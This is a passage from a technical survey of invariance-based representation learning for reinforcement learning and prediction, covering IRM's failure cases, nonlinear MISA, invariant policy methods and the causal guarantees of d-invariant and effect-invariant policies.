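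*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a solution of this kind is selected. The target $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input, $X_1$, is a copy of $Y$ whose sign is flipped with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. The second, $X_2$, is a copy whose sign is flipped with probability $\beta$, which varies between environments. The example simplifies Colored-MNIST, a test by Arjovsky and colleagues in which a handwritten digit's shape is a stable clue to its label and its artificial colour is an unstable one.

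IRM works as intended when $\alpha = 0.25$ and the two training environments have $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Both the exact and scalar-multiplier versions ignore $X_2$ and predict $0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on $X_1$. In a test environment with $\beta = 0.9$, their risk is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for pooled training.

Now let $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in training. The table gives the predictions for $X_1 = +1$. To get those for $X_1 = -1$, reverse the signs of both inputs and the prediction.

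| Method | Prediction if $X_2 = +1$ | Prediction if $X_2 = -1$ | Risk, $\beta = 0.2$ | Risk, $\beta = 0.25$ | Risk, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar multiplier | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scalar version relies on $X_2$ even more than pooled training does, and its test risk is twice that of exact IRM. A short calculation shows why. Call the two predictions $p$ and $q$. The slope is zero when

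$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,p^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,q^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,p + (\beta - 0.1)\,q.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a solution that works for two values of $\beta$ works for all of them. Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves

$$(p - q)\,\bigl(0.8(p + q) - 1\bigr) = 0.$$

Either $p = q$, which gives the zero predictor and the correct answer of 0.8, or $p + q = 1.25$, which gives the pair 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. These extra solutions satisfy the condition in every environment of the family, so adding environments cannot rule them out. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct environments of this kind already determine the full set of invariant predictors, under either definition.

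The extra solutions pass because the scalar version tests only a single multiplier, which rescales all predictions together. In the environment with $\beta = 0.2$, the best predictions are 0.946 when the inputs agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The scalar version predicts 0.956 and 0.294, so the first is too high and the second too low. No common multiplier reduces the total loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero. Exact IRM allows any function of the features, which could correct the two predictions separately. But with $\beta = 0.25$ the best predictions are 0.929 and 0.5, so the two environments would need different corrections, and exact IRM rejects these features.

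Raising $\lambda$ makes the result worse in this example, because it moves the solution from pooled training towards the scalar version. More environments help only if they change which solution has the lowest average risk. The correct predictor has the lowest average risk if the average $\beta$ in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71, so training on any number of environments that all have $\beta$ below 0.28 gives the same result.

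Limited data cause a further problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which $\alpha$ was exactly 0.25 and changed the values to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 to imitate sampling error. The scalar version then predicted zero for every input, because no other predictor satisfied the condition exactly. They know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and this result shows that a very large value is risky with a small dataset. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a different failure case, in which a predictor has a small penalty because it uses the spurious features only on observations that are rare in training.

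### The parts of nonlinear MISA

IRM learns features for one target, but an agent also needs features that predict what happens next. Zhang and colleagues therefore build nonlinear MISA around a model of the whole decision process. It has seven parts:

- a shared encoder $\phi$, which should extract the latent state from an observation;
- a nuisance encoder $\psi_e$ for each environment, which should extract everything else;
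- a shared dynamics model $f_s$, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action;
- a dynamics model $f_\eta^e$ for each environment, which does the same for the nuisance variables;
- a decoder $g$, which turns the two predictions into a predicted next observation;
- a reward model $\rho$, which receives the output of the shared encoder but not that of the nuisance encoder;
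- a classifier $C$, which predicts the environment label from the output of the shared encoder.

The first term of the loss is the error in predicting the next observation $x'$:

$$J_D = \sum_e \mathbb E_e \left\| g\bigl(f_s(\phi(x), a),\, f_\eta^e(\psi_e(x), a)\bigr) - x' \right\|^2.$$

The second is the error in predicting the reward:

$$J_R = \sum_e \mathbb E_e \bigl( \rho(\phi(x), a, \phi(x')) - r \bigr)^2.$$

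The full loss is

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\bigl(C(\phi(x))\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the classifier learns to identify the environment from the current features. In the other, the encoder changes the features so that the classifier becomes less certain.

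Without the entropy term, the shared encoder could keep the wallpaper along with the plates, since doing so does not hurt either prediction. Without the reward term, it could optimize the entropy term by outputting a constant, leaving the nuisance encoders to encode everything. The observation term makes the two encoders together keep enough information to predict the next image, and the environment-specific parts can encode the wallpaper.

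However, these terms do not guarantee that the shared encoder keeps the whole latent state. In cart-pole, for example, position and angle suffice for the reward, so the shared encoder could keep only those two variables while each nuisance encoder keeps a complete copy of the observation, including the velocities. The shared features would then be nearly useless for balancing the pole, but the reward model would still be accurate, and the environment-specific dynamics models could predict the next observation by themselves. The loss does not penalise this outcome because it never compares the predicted next latent state with the encoding of the next observation.

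Two things make this outcome less likely in practice. The shared dynamics model learns from data from all environments, so it may learn faster than the separate models. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues also use the shared encoder for the agent's policy and its estimates of future reward, and those estimates are inaccurate without the velocities.

The shared encoder can also keep unnecessary information. The entropy term acts only on information that helps identify the environment, so it does not discourage the encoder from representing a lamp that blinks the same way in both kitchens. In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues penalize the size of the shared features, which discourages surplus information of any kind.

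### When the true state reveals the environment

The classifier term has a deeper problem. Suppose each environment supplies the same amount of data, and let $p_e(z)$ be the probability of the encoded value $z$ in environment $e$. The best possible classifier gives environment $e$ the probability

$$C_e(z) = \frac{p_e(z)}{\sum_{e'} p_{e'}(z)}.$$

Its entropy is at the maximum for every $z$ only if $p_e(z)$ is the same in all environments, so the term pushes the encoder towards features that occur equally often everywhere. A model-irrelevance abstraction instead requires that the same state lead to the same rewards and next states, however often the agent visits it.

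The two requirements conflict if the agent visits the latent states at different rates in different environments. Suppose the sink contains dirty plates 80% of the time in one kitchen and 20% of the time in the other. An encoder that reports only whether the plates are dirty discards the wallpaper, but the classifier can still identify the kitchen with 80% accuracy. The entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 if the encoder outputs a constant.

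How much harm this does depends on the weights. Suppose the reward is 1 when there are dirty plates to wash and 0 otherwise. An encoder that drops the plates raises the squared error in the reward by 0.25 and the entropy by 0.19, so it achieves a lower loss if $\alpha_C$ is more than about 1.3 times $\alpha_R$. If the reward is 0.1 instead of 1, this threshold falls to 0.013. (The calculation leaves out the observation term, because the nuisance encoders can supply the missing information about the plates.)

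Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* that most reinforcement learning agents choose actions based on observations, so agents in different environments visit different states. Simply aligning the encoded observations will then fail to match each state with the same state in another environment. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection for ordinary prediction. In their example, the variance of the true cause differs between environments, so a method that equalises the distribution of features would reject that cause.

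The problem may fade during training if all environments share the same starting states and one policy acts in all of them. Once the policy depends only on the latent state, it visits the states at the same rates in every environment, and the correct encoder's output no longer reveals which environment an observation came from. But the stored data still include earlier behaviour. If the data come from people who acted differently in each environment, such as doctors in two hospitals, the mismatch in visit rates is permanent.

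ICP returns no variables when the reward's ancestors have the same distribution in every environment. Differences in their distributions across environments help ICP identify these variables, but also lead the classifier term to discard them.

Han and colleagues avoid the problem by changing how they collect part of the data. They record a sequence of actions in one environment and repeat exactly the same actions in the others. If the starting state is nearly fixed and the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the agent passes through almost the same states each time, whatever the background looks like. They then train the encoder to match these observations. For $B$ action sequences, the matching loss is

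$$L_{\text{match}} = \mathbb E \left\| \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} h(\phi(x_b^{e})) - \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} h(\phi(x_b^{e'})) \right\|^2,$$

where $x_b^e$ is the observation in environment $e$ after action sequence $b$ and $h$ is a fixed random function. An encoder that outputs a constant would make this loss zero, so they add a second term that rewards large distances between the encodings of different observations from the same environment:

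$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\,\mathbb E \left\| \phi(x^e) - \phi(\tilde x^e) \right\|^2.$$

In the experiments, only 15% of the data needed to come from repeating the same actions. The method suits a simulator, where repeating actions is easy. It would not work with hospital records, because nobody can give a second group of patients the same treatments after the fact.

The same objection applies to other methods with adversarial classifiers, because they also push the encoder to make the distribution of states equal across environments. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict the background and reverses the sign of its gradient before updating the encoder, so the encoder learns to increase the classifier's error. *Domain-Adversarial and Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning* (2020) also gives the environment label to the encoder and decoder.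 The decoder can then use the label to reproduce each environment's appearance, which reduces the need for the latent state to contain that information, but the encoder is still trained against the classifier.

### Invariance of actions, values and dynamics

Nonlinear MISA looks for features with the same rewards and dynamics in every environment. Other methods apply invariance to different quantities:

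| Method | Same in every environment | May differ between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear MISA | Reward and next latent state, given the latent state and action | Appearance and nuisance dynamics |
| Invariant policy optimization | Best action, given the features | Observations, dynamics and rewards, if the best action stays the same |
| Critic penalty | Expected return, given the features | Anything that leaves this relation unchanged |
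| Hidden-parameter block MDP | Reward, and dynamics once a hidden parameter is known | The hidden parameter and appearance |
| Invariant causal imitation learning | Expert's action and latent dynamics | Appearance and nuisance dynamics |

#### One policy for every environment

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapt IRM by replacing the predictor with a policy $\pi$ and the risk with the expected return $G^e$ in each environment:

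$$\max_{\phi,\,\pi} \sum_e G^e(\pi \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} G^e(\bar\pi \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Finding a policy that works in every environment can be easier than finding a model that holds in all of them. For example, a door with a stiff hinge moves differently from a door with a loose one, but the best way to open both may be to hook the handle.

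To solve the problem they use a method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which treats the environments as players in a game. Each environment has its own policy $\pi^e$, but the agent always acts on the average of all $N$ policies,

$$\pi^{\text{av}} = \frac1N \sum_e \pi^e.$$

The algorithm updates each environment's policy in turn, keeping the others fixed, to raise the average policy's return in that environment. When actions are discrete, it computes the average policy by averaging the scores that the policies give each action and then converting the averages into probabilities.

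Suppose there are two environments and the action is a single number. If the best action for given features is 3 in both environments, the game can settle with policies that output 5 and 1, or any other pair with an average of 3. If the best actions for the same features are 3 and 4, no pair has an average that is best in both environments. Each turn then moves one policy further up or down to cancel the other's last change, and the game never settles. Under technical conditions on the policies, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the invariant policies.

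In most of their experiments, Sonar and colleagues set $\phi$ to the identity instead of training an encoder, so the policies receive the raw observation. They found little benefit from learning $\phi$.

It is unclear how much the invariance constraint helps in this setting. In a block MDP the observation determines the state, so a flexible enough policy can be optimal in every training environment even if it uses nuisance variables. In one of the paper's examples, keys are red in one training environment and green in the other. A policy that looks for something red or green can be optimal in both and still fail when the key is grey.

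The same is true of their linear test, a version of the two-block problem of Song and colleagues. The state has 20 variables, and the observation consists of a stable block of 20 numbers and an unstable block of 1,000. The policy is a matrix with 20,400 entries. Choosing the optimal action in every state of one environment imposes 400 linear equations on those entries, so ten environments impose at most 4,000. Infinitely many policies satisfy all these equations, and most of them use the unstable block. The better results that Sonar and colleagues report on new environments therefore probably come more from how the game guides training than from the constraint itself.

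#### Penalties on the critic

Many agents have two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return. The critic learns from the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\phi(x')) - V(\phi(x)),$$

which compares its estimate $V$ for the current observation with the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next one. As da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, one can apply the IRM penalty to this error. If the target $r + \gamma V(\phi(x'))$ is held fixed, the scalar condition becomes

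$$\mathbb E_e\bigl[\delta\, V(\phi(x))\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

Zhang and colleagues used an IRM penalty on the critic as a comparison for MISA in cart-pole, where it was less effective.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they say that the penalty steers the features towards the causal ancestors of reward and future states. The penalty's condition has the same form as the one in the two-bit example, so features that are non-invariant or merely stable can also satisfy it. They also describe the penalty as removing features that give a low error in one environment and a high error in another, but the error can vary for harmless reasons, as in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues where the target is noisier in the second environment.

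Another difficulty is that the expected return depends on the policy. Early in training, the robot may recognise the sink in one kitchen but not in the other. The same dirty plate then leads to a high return in the first kitchen and a low one in the second, so even the true latent state fails the invariance condition. The relation between state and return becomes stable only when the policy behaves similarly in both kitchens, which the penalty is supposed to achieve.

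The survey also introduces CausalPPO, an algorithm that withholds the spurious features from both networks. Someone must already know which features are spurious, so its success does not show that a penalty can identify them.

#### Environments with different dynamics

In *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020) use the environment label as an input, whereas most of the methods so far try to learn features that don't reveal it. They consider environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics, such as roads in different weather. A hidden parameter $\theta$, fixed within each episode, accounts for the difference. One network estimates $\theta$ from the environment label, and a single dynamics model $T(s, a, \theta)$ covers every environment.

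They want similar environments to have similar parameters. The distance between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ should therefore match the largest difference in dynamics that the two parameters produce for any state and action. They measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to obtain the other. For two normal distributions with means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the version they use is

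$$W_2^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \bigl\| \Sigma_1^{1/2} - \Sigma_2^{1/2} \bigr\|_F^2,$$

where the last term sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrix square roots.

The training loss for a pair of environments is

$$L = \alpha_\theta \bigl( \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| - W_2(T_1, T_2) \bigr)^2 + \|T(s_1, a_1, \theta_1) - s_1'\|^2 + \|T(s_2, a_2, \theta_2) - s_2'\|^2,$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the predicted distributions of the next state. The first term prevents arbitrary parameters, and the other two make the model predict correctly in each environment. In a new environment, the agent can estimate $\theta$ from a small amount of data. If it has none, it uses the average of the training parameters. This is reasonable if the new road is about as slippery as the old ones, but a poor guess if it is covered in ice.

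The definition compares the dynamics of two environments at the same state and action, but the practical loss draws $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately from the two environments. As written, the loss can therefore assign different parameters to environments with identical dynamics because the sampled states differ. As with the classifier term, differences in what the agent visited can look like differences between the environments. The loss also has no term that removes nuisance variables from the latent state, so if the background moves differently in each environment, $\theta$ could end up describing the background.

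#### Imitating an expert

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, consider an agent that has recordings of an expert but no reward signal and no chance to practise. They assume that the expert's actions depend only on a latent state shared by all environments, so the probability of each expert action given that state is invariant. Anything the expert responds to, such as the wallpaper in a room, is therefore part of the state, and the agent should copy the response.

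Their method keeps nonlinear MISA's shared encoder, environment-specific nuisance encoders, separate dynamics models, decoder and entropy term. It replaces the reward model with a policy trained to predict the expert's action from the shared features. In cart-pole, training this policy encourages the encoder to keep the velocities, since the expert's action depends on them.

The method also penalises the mutual information between the two sets of features, which measures how much one reveals about the other. This discourages the nuisance encoders from storing a second copy of the latent state, as they could in MISA. Another neural network, trained at the same time, estimates the mutual information.

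A final term addresses a common weakness of imitation. A small mistake can take the agent to a situation the expert never encountered, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger mistakes. Bica and colleagues first train a function to give low values, called energies, to observations like the expert's and high values to others. They then use the learned dynamics to predict the observation that would follow the agent's chosen action, and penalise actions that lead to high-energy observations.

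Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they state that the classifier term requires the latent state to have the same distribution in every environment. This assumption is more plausible for imitation than for general reinforcement learning. If one expert acts in all environments, responds only to the latent state and starts from the same distribution of states, it will visit each state at the same rate in every environment. The assumption is less plausible for two hospitals with different patients, even if their doctors follow the same rules.

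### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on invariant encoders has revised the IRM penalty and the use of environment labels. The three methods below address supervised prediction, so applying them to a reinforcement-learning agent would require choosing a prediction target, such as the reward or the next state.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows theoretically that the IRMv1 penalty works less well when the training environments are too similar. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond those environments, which gives two new penalty terms. The idea comes from an earlier method that combined the risks of the training environments using weights that sum to one but may be negative. Weights of 1.5 and $-0.5$, for example, exaggerate the difference between two environments. Extrapolation should help when the penalty is small but not zero.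 It would not fix the two-bit example, because the slope there is exactly zero in every environment, so any weighted combination of the slopes is also zero.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reformulates IRM and also covers data without environment labels. For this case it draws on ZIN, which assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of basic ones and learns the mixture weights. This could be useful for a robot whose recordings span several rooms with no record of where one room ends and the next begins.

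*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) keeps the labels and models the environment explicitly. It allows both the distribution of observations and the relation between observations and target to differ between environments. In its example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, each hospital is an environment with its own imaging procedures. The environment may also affect the causal features, for example if one hospital admits sicker patients. An encoder trained to hide the hospital would then tend to discard signs of the disease. The method evaluates predictors by their average risk over environments, assuming that new hospitals come from the same distribution as the training ones. A predictor with low average risk can still have a large error in an unusual hospital.

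## What the proofs say about invariance and causation

Causal relations are invariant under fairly mild conditions, and the proof takes a few lines. Methods such as ICP and IRM rely on the converse, that an invariant relation is causal. The converse needs much stronger conditions, which a handful of training environments will rarely meet.

### From causes to invariance

The relation between a target and its direct causes does not change when we intervene on variables other than the target. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear structural causal models, and the result holds even if the interventions rearrange the causal graph among those other variables.

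Invariance can identify causes only if the environments break the relations that are not causal. In the earlier example, the target is $Y = X + \varepsilon$ with noise of variance 1, and a display $Z$ shows $Y$ with an error of variance 0.01. The best prediction from both variables gives the display a weight of 0.99. In an environment where the display's error has variance 1, that weight drops to 0.5, so the set containing both variables fails the test. When $X$ is the only predictor, its weight is 1 in both environments. ICP can identify all the direct causes if each variable other than the target has an environment that intervenes on it alone, because every set that passes then contains all the direct causes. Some of these sets also include irrelevant variables with a weight of zero, but the intersection of the sets does not.

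### Non-causal variables that pass

Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest failure in their Proposition 1. They suppose that one variable $x_m$ has the same value $v_m$ in every training environment. It could be a thermostat that reads 20 degrees in every kitchen. Let $S$ be the set of the reward's ancestors. Two observations that agree on $S$ and on the thermostat still have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. $S$ with the thermostat added is therefore also a model-irrelevance abstraction over the training environments. Now suppose the reading fluctuates in a test kitchen:

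$$x_m = v_m + \text{noise}.$$

A group that always led to other groups with a reading of 20 now almost never does, so the abstraction is no longer valid across the whole family.

The test kitchen on its own still satisfies both conditions, because the thermostat affects nothing and each reading is independent of the last. Only the match between kitchens fails. The harm comes from what the agent has learned using these features. Suppose the reward is $s + 2$ and $x_m$ is always 1 in training. The linear predictor $s + c\,x_m + d$ is then exact whenever $c + d = 2$. Gradient descent starting from zero gives $c$ and $d$ identical updates, so both end at 1. If $x_m$ later varies with variance $\sigma^2$, the predictor's mean squared error is $\sigma^2$.

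ICP would leave the thermostat out, since $S$ passes without it. But it would also leave out a real cause that never varied, such as a water supply that never failed during training, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

Invariance methods can also fail to detect a spurious variable that varies a great deal, if its relation to the target is the same in all the training environments. Suppose the display keeps its error variance of 0.01 while the variance of $X$ rises from 1 in one environment to 100 in the other. The best weights on $X$ and $Z$ are still 0.01 and 0.99 in both. IRM and the rule that picks the most predictive invariant set would keep the display, because it reduces the squared error from 1 to about 0.01. If the display then sticks at zero in an environment where $X$ has variance 1, the error is 1.98, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses only $X$.

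In principle ICP would still return $X$ here, but the display alone nearly passes the test, because its residual variances in the two environments differ by half a percent or less. With a realistic amount of data the display probably would pass, and the intersection of the accepted sets would then be empty. Peters and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the environments are identical, every subset of variables passes if the data are also normally distributed.

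Whether a sensor passes the test can depend on how accurate it is. The earlier sensor, whose noise had variance 0.01, would probably still pass when the variance of the state went from 1 to 4. With noise of variance 1, the best weight on the sensor would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the test would easily reject it. Both sensors are effects of the state and work the same way in both environments, so the test separates them by accuracy and not by their causal role.

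An agent should keep the accurate sensor. A camera image is always an effect of the latent state, so an agent restricted to causes of the state could not use the image at all. When the input is an image, "causal features" can only mean features from which the agent can recover the causes.

### Where the environments may differ

Two results in the paper by Zhang and colleagues have conflicting requirements for the training environments. Theorem 1 allows interventions only on variables that are not ancestors of the reward. Under Proposition 1, linear MISA can identify the reward's ancestors if the environments satisfy the conditions of Peters and colleagues for each ancestor. Those conditions require interventions on the ancestors themselves.

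Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that if the interventions act on the ancestors, ICP "will still find the correct causal variables", but those variables will no longer form a model-irrelevance abstraction over all the environments together, because the same state would lead to different next states in different environments.

If the interventions stay outside the ancestors, ICP tends to return nothing. If they act on the ancestors, the assurance about ICP seems too optimistic for a method that runs ICP recursively. Linear MISA uses each ancestor first as a candidate cause and later as a target. An environment that changes the noise in the pole's angle helps when the reward is the target. But when the target is the next value of the angle, the same environment intervenes on the target, which violates an assumption of ICP's guarantee. The user could leave that environment out of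 that run, but would then have to know what each environment changed, and one of ICP's main attractions was that users didn't need to know this.

Changing where episodes start may be a better way to get the variation ICP needs. If the pole begins nearly upright in one environment and at a steep angle in another, the distribution of the ancestors differs but every transition probability stays the same, so the environments still form a block MDP. This difference fades as an episode goes on, which makes the early steps the most informative.

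| What differs between training environments | Can ICP find the ancestors? | Are the ancestors a valid shared abstraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance variables only | No, it tends to return nothing | Yes |
| How the ancestors evolve | Partly, since some runs have an altered target | No |
| Where the ancestors start | Yes, if the starting values vary enough | Yes |

Sometimes the user cannot choose, because the dynamics differ, as on dry and icy roads. The ancestors may still be the right features, but one shared dynamics model will be wrong. The agent then needs something like the hidden parameter from the previous section to represent the difference.

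### Hidden variables

The results so far assume that the agent observes everything that affects the reward. If two states with different expected returns can produce the same observation, Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of any shared abstraction, but they don't say which features to keep.

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) take up that question for contextual bandits in *Invariant Policy Learning*. The agent observes some variables, chooses one action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. In their multi-environment version, each environment has its own distribution of observed variables $X$ and hidden variables $U$, but the function that computes the reward from $X$, $U$ and the action is the same in all of them. Invariance matters here only because of $U$, since training on data pooled across environments is already optimal when nothing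 relevant is hidden.

Their first example has one hidden variable $U$ and two observed ones:

$$X_1 = \gamma_e U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = \alpha_e + \varepsilon_2.$$

The reward is $\beta_1 X_2 + U$ plus noise for action 0, and $\beta_2 X_2 - U$ plus noise for action 1. Knowing $U$ would help the agent choose an action. $X_1$ carries information about $U$, but the coefficient $\gamma_e$ that links the two depends on the environment.

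To put numbers on this, let $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = -1$ and $\alpha_e = 0$, and let $U$ and all the noise terms be normal with variance 1. If $\gamma_e = 1$ in training, the best guess for $U$ is $X_1/2$, so the best policy chooses action 0 whenever $X_2 + X_1/2$ is positive. A policy that ignores $X_1$ chooses action 0 whenever $X_2$ is positive. Their expected rewards are:

| Environment | Policy using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Policy using $X_2$ only |
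|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_e = 1$ (training) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| $X_1$ has the same variance but is unrelated to $U$ | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma_e = -1$ | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma_e = -3$ | −0.21 | 0.80 |

Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of variables $S$ d-invariant if the reward is d-separated from the environment given $S$, for an agent that bases its actions on $S$ alone. D-separation is a rule for reading independence off a causal graph. The set containing only $X_2$ is d-invariant, but a set that includes $X_1$ is not, because what $X_1$ implies about $U$ depends on the environment. An $X_1$ value of 2 suggests that $U$ is about 1 when $\gamma_e = 1$ and about $-1$ when $\gamma_e = -1$.

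A d-invariant set can contain variables that merely correlate with the reward. In a second graph, $U$ also influences a variable $X_3$ through a mechanism that no environment changes. The set containing $X_2$ and $X_3$ is d-invariant, so the agent can use $X_3$ as a stable clue to the hidden variable $U$.

Their main theorem concerns the policy that earns the most in training among all those that use only a d-invariant set. In every environment, this policy does at least as well as always choosing the same action. Under two further assumptions it also has the best worst-case reward of all policies, invariant or not:

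$$\min_{e} \mathbb E_e^{\pi^*}[R] \;\ge\; \min_{e} \mathbb E_e^{\pi}[R] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The more important assumption is that some environments remove the confounding. For every environment, there must be another with the same distribution of observed variables in which the hidden variables do not influence the unstable ones. The second row of the table is such an environment, and using $X_1$ there lowers the reward from 0.80 to 0.65. The other assumption is that every hidden variable affects the reward directly. Without it, there can be several d-invariant sets, and the training data may not be enough to determine which is best in other environments.

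If no environment removes the confounding, ignoring $X_1$ can be a mistake. If $\gamma_e$ were always between 0.9 and 1, the policy that uses both variables would earn at least 0.96 in every environment, compared with 0.80 for the invariant policy. The choice therefore depends on how much the user expects future environments to differ from the training ones.

The theorem assumes the d-invariant sets are known. To learn them from data, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that any set invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. They note that identical training environments would violate this assumption. The thermostat and the unchanging display also violate it.

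### Invariance that an old policy hides

Most reinforcement-learning data come from an agent or person already following some policy, which can make a d-invariant set look unstable. In the numerical example, suppose the old policy chose action 0 with probability 0.9 when $X_1$ was positive and with probability 0.1 otherwise. For any value of $X_2$, the average recorded reward is then 0.45 in an environment with $\gamma_e = 1$ and $-0.45$ in one with $\gamma_e = -1$. A standard test would reject $X_2$ because the environment changed $X_1$, which changed the old policy's actions and so the reward.

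The remedy of Saengkyongam and colleagues is to resample the records so that they resemble data from a different policy, one that uses only the variables under test. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi_S$ the test policy, a record with observation $x$ and action $a$ gets the weight

$$r = \frac{\pi_S(a \mid x_S)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}.$$

They draw a smaller dataset according to these weights and run an ordinary invariance test on it.

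Suppose the test policy always chooses action 0. Records with action 1 get a weight of zero. Records with action 0 get a weight of about 1.1 if $X_1$ was positive and 10 if it was not. In the resampled data, the average reward given $X_2$ is $X_2$ in both environments, so $X_2$ passes. $X_1$ fails because the average reward given $X_1$ is $X_1/2$ in one environment and $-X_1/2$ in the other.

Under the assumptions of Saengkyongam and colleagues, testing a set with a single test policy is enough in theory, but the choice of policy can matter a lot in practice. For example, a test policy that picks between the two actions by coin toss would make the average reward given $X_1$ zero in both environments, because the effects of $U$ under the two actions cancel. They suggest testing each action separately and correcting for the number of tests. Alternatively, the user can use half of the data to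 find the test policy that makes violations easiest to detect, then run the test on the other half.

The old policy must have given every action some chance in every situation, or the weights are undefined. Actions that it rarely took receive large weights, so the method needs a lot of data. Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated a version of their example 500 times at each of several sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 records in total. The test accepted $X_2$ at a high rate at every sample size and rejected the other sets more often as the number of records grew. For the same total number of records, it rejected them more often when the records came from more environments.

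ICP's guarantee also extends to this setting. If at least one d-invariant set exists, the intersection of all accepted sets contains only causal ancestors of the reward, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in large samples. This holds even with hidden variables, but the intersection can again be empty.

### When only the effect of an action is stable

To choose between two treatments, a doctor needs to know only which will help the patient more, not how well the patient would do with neither. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) use this to weaken the invariance requirement in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. They call a set of variables effect-invariant if the average difference in outcome between treatments, given those variables, is the same in every environment.

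In their example the environment $e$ is either 1 or $-1$, $X$ is observed, $U$ is hidden, and the treatment $T$ is 0 or 1:

$$X = eU + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The environment enters the outcome directly through the term $2e$. For a patient with $X = 0$, the expected outcome without treatment is 2 in one environment and $-2$ in the other, and with treatment it is 3 and $-1$. No set of observed variables is fully invariant, so the method from the 2021 paper would have no set to use. But the benefit of treatment is $1 + X$ in both environments, so the best rule in both is to treat patients whose $X$ is above $-1$. On a sample from this model, the test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and the test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

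Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that a set $S$ is effect-invariant exactly when the expected outcome splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_e[Y \mid X_S = x,\, T = t] = \psi(x, t) + \nu(x, e).$$

The treatment appears only in the first part and the environment only in the second. One of the tests fits a regression that lets the effect of treatment vary by environment and checks whether the variation is zero. The test remains valid even if the model for $\nu$ is wrong, which is useful because $\nu$ may be complicated and the policy doesn't depend on it.

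Effect-invariance doesn't help when a hidden variable changes the effect of the action and the hidden variable's relation to the observed variables changes across environments. In the bandit example, the difference in reward between the actions includes $2U$, and the relation between $X_1$ and $U$ depends on the environment. In the treatment example, $U$ adds the same amount to the outcome with or without treatment, so it cancels out of the treatment effect.

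The guarantees are close to those for d-invariant policies. In a new environment, the best effect-invariant policy is at least as good as any fixed treatment. If some possible environment makes the unstable variables useless, the policy also has the largest worst-case advantage over a baseline treatment. The proofs again assume that effect-invariance in training carries over to the new environment.

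One could relax the requirement further by requiring only that the best action be the same in every environment, as Sonar and colleagues do in invariant policy optimization. Saengkyongam and colleagues found this condition too weak to support their guarantees. Both of their papers deal with single decisions. In a task with many steps, an action's effect includes the states it leads to, so that part of the effect would have to be stable too.

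### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its objective, however it was trained. Their premises are much stronger than training on a few environments, so the result does not show that such training produces a causal model.

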